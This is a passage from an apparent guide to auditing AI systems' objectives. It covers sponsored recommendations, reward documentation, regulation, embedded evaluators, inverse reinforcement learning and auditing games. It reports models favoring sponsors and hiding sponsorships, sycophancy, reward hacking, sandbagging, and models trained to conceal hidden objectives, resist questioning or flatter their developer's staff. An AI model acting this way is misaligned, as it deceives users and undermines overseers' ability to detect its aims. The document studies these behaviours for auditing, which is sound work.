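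Critics doubt that the promises will last. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, notes that OpenAI describes its principles in the present tense and does not commit to keeping them. Communicate Online reported that Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in The New York Times about the company's commercial incentives. According to the same report, OpenAI ranks user trust above user value, advertiser value and revenue in its internal decisions. An auditor could test that ranking by asking for cases in which the company turned down revenue to protect trust.

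In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, chatbots sponsored by businesses that people can talk to after clicking an ad. A sponsored agent has a different operator with a different interest, so an audit of ChatGPT's own answers does not cover it.

The economics of this are still mostly theoretical. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a company that chooses its assistant's quality, the amount of advertising and the subscription price together. Better answers make ads more valuable, so the company has a reason to improve the assistant, but the ads make the answers less useful. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) proposes putting ads inside the reply and aims to approximately maximize "social welfare", which it defines as the advertisers' benefit plus the platform's. The proposal also aims for ads that are relevant and not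 misleading, but its definition of welfare leaves out users' gains and losses. An auditor who reads that a system maximizes welfare should check whose welfare it counts.

### When the assistant has something to sell

Some assistants recommend products themselves, so the conflict of interest applies to the answer itself. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt said the company earned a commission from certain airlines and encouraged the model to favor them, without requiring it. The model then had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

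Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Among the newer models, the rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it to customers who seemed well off 64% of the time, compared with 49% for those who seemed poorer.

The customer's loss can be much larger than the company's gain. If the cheap flight costs $400, the sponsored one costs $760, and the commission is 10%, the customer pays $360 more so that the company can earn $76.

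In a second experiment, the customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, and models often brought up a sponsored alternative. The researchers checked the replies with another language model and found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers, so an audit that checked only those facts would have passed every model. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and left out the flight's price 21% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus never described the sponsored flight more favorably than the one the customer wanted, but it did not disclose the sponsorship in about 98% of cases.

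Many models became more helpful when instructed in the system prompt to act only in the customer's interest, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reran the four experiments on twelve models and found that a user prompt of about thirty tokens removed the preference for sponsored products in all twelve. This suggests the preference depends on customers not asking for a plain comparison, much as the loyalty penalty in insurance depends on people not checking other quotes. Few customers will know to ask, so an auditor should also test the assistant with ordinary requests.

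The exception was harmful sponsored products. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 recommended a predatory lender in 71% of relevant conversations when the lender was a sponsor. A person in that position needs to be told not to take the loan, and a comparison of lenders may not tell them that.

These results describe what models do when an operator's prompt gives them a commercial incentive. They don't show that ChatGPT's ads change its answers, and OpenAI says it keeps the two apart. They also don't cover models trained on sales or models released since the tests. As with pricing agents, an auditor should test the exact model and prompt in use, and repeat the test after each update.

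American law already covers some of this behavior. According to Wu and colleagues, the FTC considers it deceptive to present a ranking as objective without disclosing that it depends on payment, and has criticized companies that wear people down with repeated prompts. An assistant that hides a sponsorship could therefore break the law even if everything it says about the flight is true. *Monetizing Intelligence* reports that Senator Edward Markey has questioned seven AI companies about their safeguards and introduced a bill that would ban chatbot advertising to minors. OpenAI said in January that, during its test, it would not show ads to users who said they were under 18 or whom it predicted to be. The bill would make that kind of voluntary limit a legal duty, and an auditor would then need to check how often the age prediction is wrong.

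## Obtain the objective from documents and access

An auditor who had the reward weights could work out in a few minutes whether the café assistant favors flattery. Companies rarely publish these weights, so the auditor has to ask for them. A general request for information about the algorithm lets the company choose what to send, so naming specific records is better.

### What to request

| Request | What it reveals |
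|---|---|
| Every term in the reward, target or price formula, with its weight | What the system pushes up, and what it gives up in exchange |
| Source of the preference data, with the instructions to raters | Whose approval the system learned to win |
| Launch metrics | What a new version has to improve before managers release it |
| Guardrail metrics, with their limits | How much harm to users would stop a release |
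| Results of live experiments, including rejected versions | What the company chose when its aims conflicted |
| Staff bonuses, commissions and partner contracts | Who else gains from the system's decisions |
| Change log | When the objective changed, who approved it and why |

The list works for prices and credit scores as well as AI models. At Credit Acceptance, for example, the score set what dealers received, and an auditor who asked only about the model could have missed that.

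Weights can mislead an auditor who hasn't seen the scores they apply to. Suppose correctness has 90% of the weight and approval has 10%. If one reply scores 0.05 higher on correctness and the other scores 0.75 higher on approval, the first gains 0.045 and the second gains 0.075, so the more pleasing reply wins. The request should therefore include the typical spread of each score.

A *guardrail metric* is a figure that may not worsen by more than a set amount, such as complaints per 1,000 users. If each release may raise complaints by up to 5% over the previous one, ten releases could raise them by 63% without any breaching the limit. The auditor therefore needs to know both the limit and what each release is compared with.

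Launch records are often the most informative item. Suppose a company states that it releases whichever version users like best, and its records show four decisions:

| Version | Change in user satisfaction | Change in revenue per user | Released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2% | +1% | Yes |
| B | +3% | −2% | No |
| C | −1% | +4% | Yes |
| D | −2% | −1% | No |

Revenue fits all four decisions, but satisfaction fits only A and D. Four decisions are too few to prove that revenue is the real objective, and B may have had a serious bug. Still, the company should have to explain B and C. An auditor who saw only the released versions would not learn about B, the version users liked most.

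### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed a standard document for much of this information. Existing formats, such as model cards, mostly describe a model at one point in time. A Reward Report describes what a system is optimizing for, and its authors update it as the system and its effects change. The paper notes that the same traffic model will suggest different routes depending on whether the software minimizes travel time or fuel, so describing the model alone is not enough.

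One of the paper's examples is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and meant to improve through feedback from the people who used it. A report has six sections:

1. *System details* gives the organization responsible, a contact and the dates during which the reward function is in use.
2. *Optimization intent* states the goal in words and lists the performance metrics, meaning those in the reward and any others that designers use to tune the system. It also lists oversight metrics, which designers monitor but leave out of the reward, and asks why they left them out. For BlenderBot 3, the metrics in question included conversation length and the ratio of negative to positive feedback.
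3. *Institutional interface* covers the people and organizations that the system affects, and how they can contest its decisions. For the chatbot, this meant asking who had a say in its design and who could veto its public operation.
4. *Implementation* explains how the designers built the reward, how they scaled and combined its terms, where the data came from and how often they retrain the model.
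5. *Evaluation* gives the test results and asks how well they predict what happens with real users.
6. *System maintenance* sets a date for the next review, lists events that would trigger an earlier one and keeps a changelog. A trigger for BlenderBot 3 might be an output bad enough to make Meta consider taking it offline.

The optimization section is the most useful for auditing an objective. If Meta used conversation length to tune the chatbot, it would have to list that length as a performance metric even if the reward formula didn't include it. The same rule would require developers to disclose launch metrics. A changelog would have recorded that OpenAI added a thumbs-up signal in its April 2025 update, though readers would also have needed the weight on each reward signal to see that the new one weakened the others.

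The format has two weaknesses for this purpose. The developer answers the questions, so someone still has to compare the answers with the training records. The format also has no direct question about how the company makes money from the system, so an auditor should add one.

Gilbert (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, hoped that regulators and civil society groups would use the reports, and that the reports would make it easier to hold designers liable for harm. Companies do not seem to have adopted the format for their own products. The researchers wrote the paper's four examples, which cover a game-playing program, film recommendations, traffic control and BlenderBot 3, the last with help from Meta's team. An auditor will therefore probably have to use the template as a questionnaire.

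### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes close to requiring providers to write down a system's objective. Annex IV, which lists the technical documentation for high-risk systems, calls for a description of "what the system is designed to optimise for" and of the relevance of the different parameters. Annex XI has nearly the same wording for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, but adds "as applicable".

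| | High-risk systems (Annex IV) | General-purpose models (Annex XI) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Credit scoring, hiring, pricing of life and health insurance | Large language models |
| Who may see the documentation | National authorities, and outside certifiers where the Act requires one | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| When the duty applies | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products | Since 2 August 2025, or from 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |

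The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, set the current dates for high-risk systems, postponing those for credit scoring and hiring by more than a year. Open-source general-purpose models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the Act classes them as posing systemic risk.

If the invented car lender operated in the EU, it would have to describe its target, total collections, in a document that a regulator could demand. That is more than American fair lending tests require. But the Act would not require the lender to choose a better target, and borrowers and independent auditors would have no right to see the document. The lender could also describe its target only as "assessing creditworthiness", though an official could check that entry against the column of training data that the model learned to predict.

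Many of the systems in earlier examples fall outside the high-risk list, including slot machines, motor insurance prices and grocery prices. Social media feeds come under another law, the Digital Services Act of 2022. Article 27 requires online platforms to publish the main parameters of their recommender systems, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Platforms must also explain any options users have to change the parameters. Small companies are exempt.

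A list of parameters can leave the objective unclear. A video platform might list viewing history, location and the age of a video without stating that it combines them to predict viewing time. A regulator could object that predicted viewing time is itself the most significant criterion. The auditor should ask for the quantity that determines the final order of the videos.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, assess the risks that their recommender systems create, and pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors have a right to see the relevant data and visit the platform's premises. The platform then publishes the audit report, but can remove confidential information. Regulators can separately order the platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms.

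This gives an auditor a decent way to find the objective. A platform must assess risks that include serious harm to users' physical and mental well-being, so the auditor can ask whether the platform examined what happens when the feed maximizes viewing time. The audit tests whether the platform has met its duties under the Act, and the Act does not require it to choose a particular objective.

### New York City's bias audits

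New York City requires much less. Local Law 144 of 2021, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to substantially assist or replace a hiring decision unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The auditor compares each group's selection rate with that of the most-selected group, through the same kind of *impact ratio* that fair lending teams use. The law sets no minimum ratio. For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median.

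Suppose an employer trains a tool to find the applicants who will accept the lowest salary. If the tool advances 40% of every group, every impact ratio is 1, the best possible result. Candidates have a right to know which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses, but not what it predicts from them. The audit would be accurate, but applicants would not know that the employer was selecting people it could underpay.

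Even compliance with this narrow duty has been hard to verify. For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt, because some employers may not use such tools, and employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences their decisions enough to count.

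The state comptroller found weak enforcement in December 2025. The city agency responsible had found one case of noncompliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

### What each level of access shows

Auditors often describe access by how far they can see into a model. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, summarize a classification by Casper and colleagues, which the table applies to the question of the objective:

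| Access | What the auditor can do | What it shows about the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Enter inputs and record outputs | Clues from behavior |
| Grey-box | See some of the inner workings, such as scores | Which options the system prefers, and by how much |
| White-box | Inspect and retrain the whole model | What the model learned |
| Outside-the-box | Read documentation, methods and internal test results | What the builders chose, and why |

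Even white-box access can leave out the objective. An assistant's weights are the numbers that training produced, while the reward function is in the training code and the launch metrics are in a presentation or a spreadsheet. A company could therefore hand over the whole model and still withhold the few pages that the auditor most needs. The code for a price rule, by contrast, may contain the formula that the rule maximizes.

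Access to staff matters because documents omit things. An engineer may know that managers always ask about a figure that isn't on any list of launch metrics. Interviews can produce gossip, so an auditor should try to confirm important claims against the records.

Poor data can defeat an audit at any level. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other predicting healthcare coverage, in which the auditor only had to compare results across groups. When the auditor worked from individual records, removing or altering data to protect privacy could greatly increase the errors. The researchers also warn that an organization could take credit for being transparent while providing poor data that leaves disparities hidden.

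Their experiments tested fairness measures, but the problem is probably at least as bad for objectives. Suppose an insurer removes from its data everyone who has been a customer for more than ten years, because there are so few that someone might identify them. Many people like Ben, whose prices would have exposed the rule, would then be missing.

The timing of access also matters. Until recently, outside evaluators of AI models often saw only the final checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, partly because many risks depend on the procedures around a model and not only on the model. It is also too late for auditing a reward, because by then the company has already chosen the reward terms and discarded the alternatives.

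### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies gave outsiders considerably more access in 2026. In February and March, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that each company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions.

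In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised a permanent team of outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his pledge, which covered "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's team had started. According to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026), six people have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories.

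Reviewers' right to publish has improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, although Anthropic made no redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact only nonpublic information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

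Gyges argues that METR can't be a real check on Anthropic because it has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges is right about authority, and a regulator would be in a much stronger position. But METR has published disagreements with Anthropic. In its November review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

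On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organizations:

| Organization | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether training encouraged models to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
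| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models to help monitor and debug training |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the pilot's publication terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

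Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out narrower terms for a six-week pilot. OpenAI decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will report which ones OpenAI declined. Transluce cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Its complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce accepts no payment for the work and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

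Critics had expected more after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. The lack of access to Slack is a serious loss for an audit of objectives, because staff are likely to discuss there why one version beat another.

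These programs only partly cover reward design. Apollo's question about training comes closest, and Apollo will have access to training data, checkpoints and records of changes to the training. But the question concerns rewards that teach a model to work against its developer. A model that flatters users because the developer's reward favors flattery isn't working against the developer. METR sets its own priorities within the training run it studies, so it could investigate flattery as a form of misaligned behavior. None of the tasks in the table includes launch metrics, advertising revenue or staff bonuses.

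Anthropic's pledge to open up its training pipelines gives evaluators more room to investigate, and a METR team could probably examine the reward if it chose to. METR's two reviews, from October and November, deal with misalignment and automated research. Either company could fill the gap by also asking its evaluators which reward terms and launch metrics tend to rise when the company earns more from its users.

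### Trade secrets

A company has legitimate reasons to keep its reward design private. Rivals could copy it, and people who want their posts or products ranked higher could exploit the exact weights. Anthropic lists training information as commercially sensitive, so its evaluators may be able to see a reward function but not publish it.

The auditor can often publish the conclusion without revealing the secret. In the café example, the auditor could read the weights in a secure room and report only that correctness falls short of the 60% it needs. This would tell the public what it needs to know while revealing very little to rivals. If even this is too sensitive, the auditor can give the full findings to a regulator or a board committee and tell readers how the omission limits the public report.

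Regulators have stronger tools but also face limits. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities must protect trade secrets in the documentation they receive. They can demand the source code of a high-risk system only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. When a regulator already holds the documents, outsiders can sometimes get them through freedom of information laws, as happened with the design of Lobstermania.

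If a company refuses a request, the auditor should record each item it withheld. "The company withheld the weights and the rejected launches" is much more informative than "access was limited", and makes it easier to ask for the same items next time. The auditor can still answer some questions without documents by testing how the system behaves.

### When training produces a different objective

Annex IV requires documentation of what a system is *designed* to optimise for, but a trained model can optimise for something else. In April 2025, OpenAI's public specification discouraged sycophancy, but the company's combined reward signals apparently encouraged it. An auditor who read only the specification would have recorded the wrong objective.

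A model can also learn something that no document mentions. Apollo Research reports that, in its joint work with OpenAI, models could increasingly favor the preferences of whatever graded them over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders as reinforcement learning continued. Good test scores may not rule this out. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught a model to game the alignment tests that companies report.

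With enough access, an auditor can find where the system's behavior departed from its stated aim. Suppose the company states that accuracy comes first, and the auditor writes 200 pairs of replies like those about the café, each with an accurate reply and a flattering one. If the reward function scores the flattering reply higher in 120 pairs, it conflicts with the stated aim, and the company needs to change the function's terms or weights. If it scores the accurate reply higher in 180 pairs but the finished assistant still flatters users half the time, the reward function's weights are a less likely cause. The auditor can then test earlier checkpoints on the same questions. If flattery jumps between two checkpoints, the change log should show what the developer changed between them.

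## Infer the objective from behaviour

An auditor who can't get the reward terms, or doesn't trust the ones the company supplied, can still study what the system chooses. Ordinary choices reveal little, because the choice that serves the user usually also makes money for the company. Suppose a shopping assistant answers 100 queries, and in 90 of them the best product for the user also pays the operator the highest commission. An assistant that optimized only for commission would pick the best product for the user in all 90 of those queries and in none of the other ten.

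A *divergence test* uses cases like those ten, in which the operator's gain and the user's interest point to different actions. The experiment that had models recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one was a test of this kind. Other systems have divergent cases too:

| System | Divergent case | Operator's gain favors | User's interest favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car lender | The borrower will probably default, but the lender will still profit | Approving the loan | Suggesting a cheaper car |
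| Insurer | Two customers have the same risk, but one rarely compares prices | Charging that customer more | Charging both the same |
| Video feed | A video holds people who later say it wasted their time | Showing it first | Showing something else |
| Companion app | The user says goodbye | Prolonging the chat | Saying goodbye |

### Building the cases

The auditor should report results on the divergent cases separately, because an overall score can hide a preference for commission. If the shopping assistant chooses the higher-commission product on half of the ten divergent queries, it still scores 95% overall. An assistant that ignores commission but makes random mistakes on 5% of all queries gets the same score. The auditor should also keep some cases where the interests agree, because an assistant that fails both kinds equally often is probably bad at choosing products.

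To build the test, the auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Settle the right answers before running the assistant. People who can't see the commissions choose the best product for each user, and the auditor drops any query on which they disagree.
2. Include options that separate rival explanations. Expensive products often pay more commission, so an assistant that merely favors expensive products can look as if it seeks commission.
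3. Swap the commissions between products and ask again, changing nothing else.
4. Run each version several times in new conversations, because replies vary.

One query can separate three explanations. Suppose a user needs a light laptop for email, and the assistant can recommend any of these:

| Laptop | Price | Commission | An assistant would pick it if it favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, light and adequate | $600 | $18 | The user's needs |
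| B, heavier | $900 | $72 | Commission |
| C, heavier still | $1,100 | $22 | High prices |

The swap in step 3 is the strongest part of the design because it leaves the user's interest unchanged. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) used the same idea in *How to train your model organism* to check medical models in which they had planted biases about sex, age and race. Their two sets of test questions differed only in whether they included the relevant detail about the patient. A model with the bias should give the biased answer often in one set and rarely in the other.

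Swapping commissions works only if the assistant has access to them, for example in its prompt or a product database. If training has built in a preference for certain brands, changing a number in the database will have no effect. The auditor then has to compare high-commission products with similar low-commission ones, which makes other explanations harder to rule out.

### How many cases are enough

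Ten divergent cases can expose an assistant that always follows commission, but they can't clear one that sometimes does. If the assistant sides with the user in all n cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that its true rate of siding with commission is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

| Divergent cases, all decided for the user | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
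| 300 | 1% |

If only a tenth of ordinary queries are divergent, the auditor would have to sample about 600 to find 60 divergent ones, so writing the 60 takes much less work. The cases also have to differ from one another, because 60 rewordings of the laptop question are closer to one case than to 60.

Swapped pairs need a different calculation, McNemar's test. Suppose the auditor runs 100 pairs and the recommendation stays the same in 80. In 17 pairs it moves toward the product that now pays more, and in 3 it moves away. If commission had no effect, moves in the two directions would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 17 to 3 would occur only about 0.3% of the time. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) required the same test on 100 samples to confirm that a model performed better with a secret password than without it.

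A statistically clear effect can still be small, so the auditor should report its size along with the probability. In this example, commission shifted the recommendation in a net 14 pairs out of 100.

### Many rewards fit the same behavior

A divergence test compares objectives that the auditor has already thought of. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead infers a reward function from recorded behavior. The analyst records the situations a system faced and what it did in each, assumes that it tends to choose actions that lead to more reward, and searches for the reward function that best explains those choices. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* lists finding out what reward a natural system optimizes as one use of the method.

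Many reward functions usually explain the same observed behavior equally well. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a reward that is the same for every action makes any behavior optimal. Even a complete record of an assistant's choices is therefore consistent with it having no objective at all.

More interesting alternatives come from *reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a system during training. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can change a reward R in the following way without changing which behavior is best:

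R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before a step and s′ is the situation after it. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The designer can choose any number for Φ in each situation, except that Φ must be zero once the interaction has ended.

Suppose an assistant can answer a question at once or keep the user chatting and answer afterward. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 while the user is chatting and 0 otherwise:

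| | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 6 | 6 |
| Keep the user chatting | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Answer after chatting | 5 | 5 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −5 |
| **Total for answering at once** | **6** | **6** |
| **Total for chatting first** | **0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5** | **9 + 0.9 × (−5) = 4.5** |

Under both rewards, the assistant does best by answering at once. R′ gives 9 extra points for chatting, but the penalty of 10 when the chat ends, discounted by 0.9, cancels them exactly. An auditor who recovered R′ might still accuse the company of rewarding its assistant for prolonging conversations, while one who recovered R would find no such reward. Neither could prove the other wrong from the assistant's behavior in this setting.

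Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best behavior unchanged. Ng and colleagues showed that, unless the analyst knows more about the system's environment, any other kind of change could make the system behave worse by the original reward.

Cao and colleagues worked out how much remains unknown when a system randomizes, taking better actions more often. This case is easier because the system's probabilities carry more information than a single best action does. Even so, the analyst lacks one number for each situation, the future reward the system expects from there. A system that faces 1,000 situations with four possible actions in each has 4,000 reward values, but its behavior determines only 3,000 of them.

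### Changing the setting to narrow the choice

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that a system's reward can remain ambiguous even with unlimited demonstrations or comparisons, so recording more of the same behaviour may not resolve the ambiguity. But Cao and colleagues prove that an analyst can recover the reward, up to a constant, by observing the same system under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

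In the chat example, suppose half of the users whom the assistant keeps chatting leave before getting an answer, and R′ gives its 9 points for the attempt whether or not the user stays. Under R, chatting first is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 5 = 2.25, so an assistant with that reward still answers at once. Under R′, it is worth 9 − 2.25 = 6.75, which is more than the 6 for answering at once, so an assistant with that reward starts prolonging conversations. An auditor can't easily change a finished model's discount factor but can simulate impatient users.

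The proof assumes the analyst knows the discount factor and how strongly the system favors better actions. Nobody knows either for a commercial chatbot. Cao and colleagues also note that many methods tacitly treat the system as looking only one step ahead. Under these methods, an assistant that prolongs a chat because a sale may follow would appear to value the chat for its own sake.

Skalse and colleagues point out that the ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same answer to the auditor's question. For example, R and R′ both correctly predict what the assistant will do with patient users. But to determine whether the company rewards long conversations, the auditor has to rule one of them out.

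### Recovering the reward of a language model

Language models are difficult subjects because they can write an enormous number of replies. One way to simplify the problem is to compare a model before and after its developer trained it with human feedback. *IR³* (2026) assumes that this training raised the probability of replies in line with their reward, so that

reward = log(probability after / probability before) + a constant for each prompt.

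Suppose training raised the chance of a flattering reply about the café from 10% to 40% and lowered the chance of an accurate one from 60% to 30%. The inferred rewards are log 4 = 1.39 and log 0.5 = −0.69, so training favored the flattering reply by about 2.1 points. The constant cancels in the subtraction because both replies answer the same prompt.

An auditor rarely knows the probability a model assigns to a whole reply. *IR³* therefore mixes one reply from the trained model with several from the original and trains a separate reward model to pick out the trained model's reply. This method needs only samples, but they must come from both models, and companies seldom offer the original. The paper notes that different rewards can still produce the same model.

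The method recovers what training changed, including unintended side effects. For GPT-4o's April 2025 update, it might have detected a shift toward flattery but could not have shown whether the thumbs-up signal caused it.

An auditor should first test such a method on a model whose reward is known, because a method that can't recover a known reward isn't ready to use on a company's system. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) sets out a suitable procedure for toxic language. The researchers train a reward model on comments with toxicity scores, use it to fine-tune a language model, infer a reward from the fine-tuned model and compare the two rewards.

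### Scoring paired answers

All this inference is unnecessary if the company lets the auditor submit text to the reward model and see the scores. The auditor can then write pairs of answers to the same prompt that differ in one feature and average the difference in score. The results for 200 pairs per feature might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Change to the answer | Average change in score |
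|---|---|
| Add a sentence of praise for the user | +0.40 |
| Correct a factual error | +0.25 |
| Add 50 words with no new information | +0.15 |
| Name a product from a sponsor | +0.02 |

This reward model rewards praise more than accuracy. If the effects add up, an answer with praise and a factual error scores 0.15 points higher than a plain, correct one, which corresponds to a predicted 54% or so chance that raters would prefer it. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1 point, each average over 200 pairs has a margin of error of about 0.14 points. The effect of padding is then barely distinguishable from zero, and the sample is too small to show whether naming a sponsor has any effect.

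Each edit should change only one feature. Adding a sentence of praise also makes the answer longer, so the auditor should compare the result with the same answer plus a neutral sentence of equal length. Scores for different prompts aren't comparable, because training on comparisons between replies to the same prompt leaves undetermined an arbitrary constant added to all of that prompt's scores.

If other signals have most of the weight in the reward, the reward model's bias toward praise may not affect the assistant much, so the auditor should look for the same bias in the assistant's replies. An assistant can also learn about its reward model's weaknesses and exploit them deliberately.

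### Finding an aim nobody has named

To test whether auditors could detect a hidden objective, Anthropic built a model in 2025 that secretly exploited supposed biases of reward models. Its habits included recommending films, urging people to vote and writing numbers with unnecessary decimal places. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 such biases, then trained it to act on them and hide the reason.

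*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which four teams investigated a model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams found the hidden objective. They could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data, and between them they used both methods, along with unusual prompts. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

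Querying did turn up some clues about the biases in the original study. Clues appeared in 1.2% of samples when researchers made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and in 11.4% when they had it complete a third-person passage about "the assistant". To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one clue, an auditor would need about 250 samples with the first method or 25 with the second.

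The open replication, based on Llama 3.3 70B, was harder to audit. Both methods almost always failed once the researchers had trained the model to resist questioning. The researchers also left five biases out of the training that taught the model to exploit such biases, and it exploited those five as well. This is good evidence that the model had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. An auditor can likewise test whether a suspicious pattern extends to products or topics that are new to the system.

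The researchers found a pattern of activity inside the replicated model that appeared when the model exploited many of its biases. The same pattern also appeared when the model processed chemistry and other technical text. The researchers already knew what to look for and did not run a blind test, so they could not tell whether an auditor would have connected the pattern to the exploitation of biases.

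### Testing the auditors

Unlike people, AI agents can play the same auditing game more than once. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single investigating agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on early ideas, and combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised the rate to 42%. Tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data were again essential. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the rates may overstate how well it would do on other models.

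For a broader test, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Several would matter in an audit of a commercial assistant, such as flattering users, encouraging emotional attachment or agreeing with people who are wrong. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools:

| Tools | Investigations that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
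| Chat, plus many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many generated prompts for the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies with generated opening words | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a tool that steers the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The honesty tool made matters worse because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued them. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, agents found 51.3% of behaviors in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. An auditor could hardly publish ten guesses because one might be true, so these rates overstate how often the agent had a usable finding.

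In one of the 14 behaviors, the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. This should particularly worry auditors, because an auditor who always uses the same account, or mentions the audit, could miss such special treatment. Ordinary chat rarely exposed the behavior, but having the model write the user's next message did so in 29 of 32 investigations of two versions of the model, because it often wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic.

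*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that agents found 83–91% of the hidden behaviors with an improved honesty tool, compared with 42–44% without steering. This result covers only models that learned their behavior from documents, and such models are easier to audit than those that learned from example conversations.

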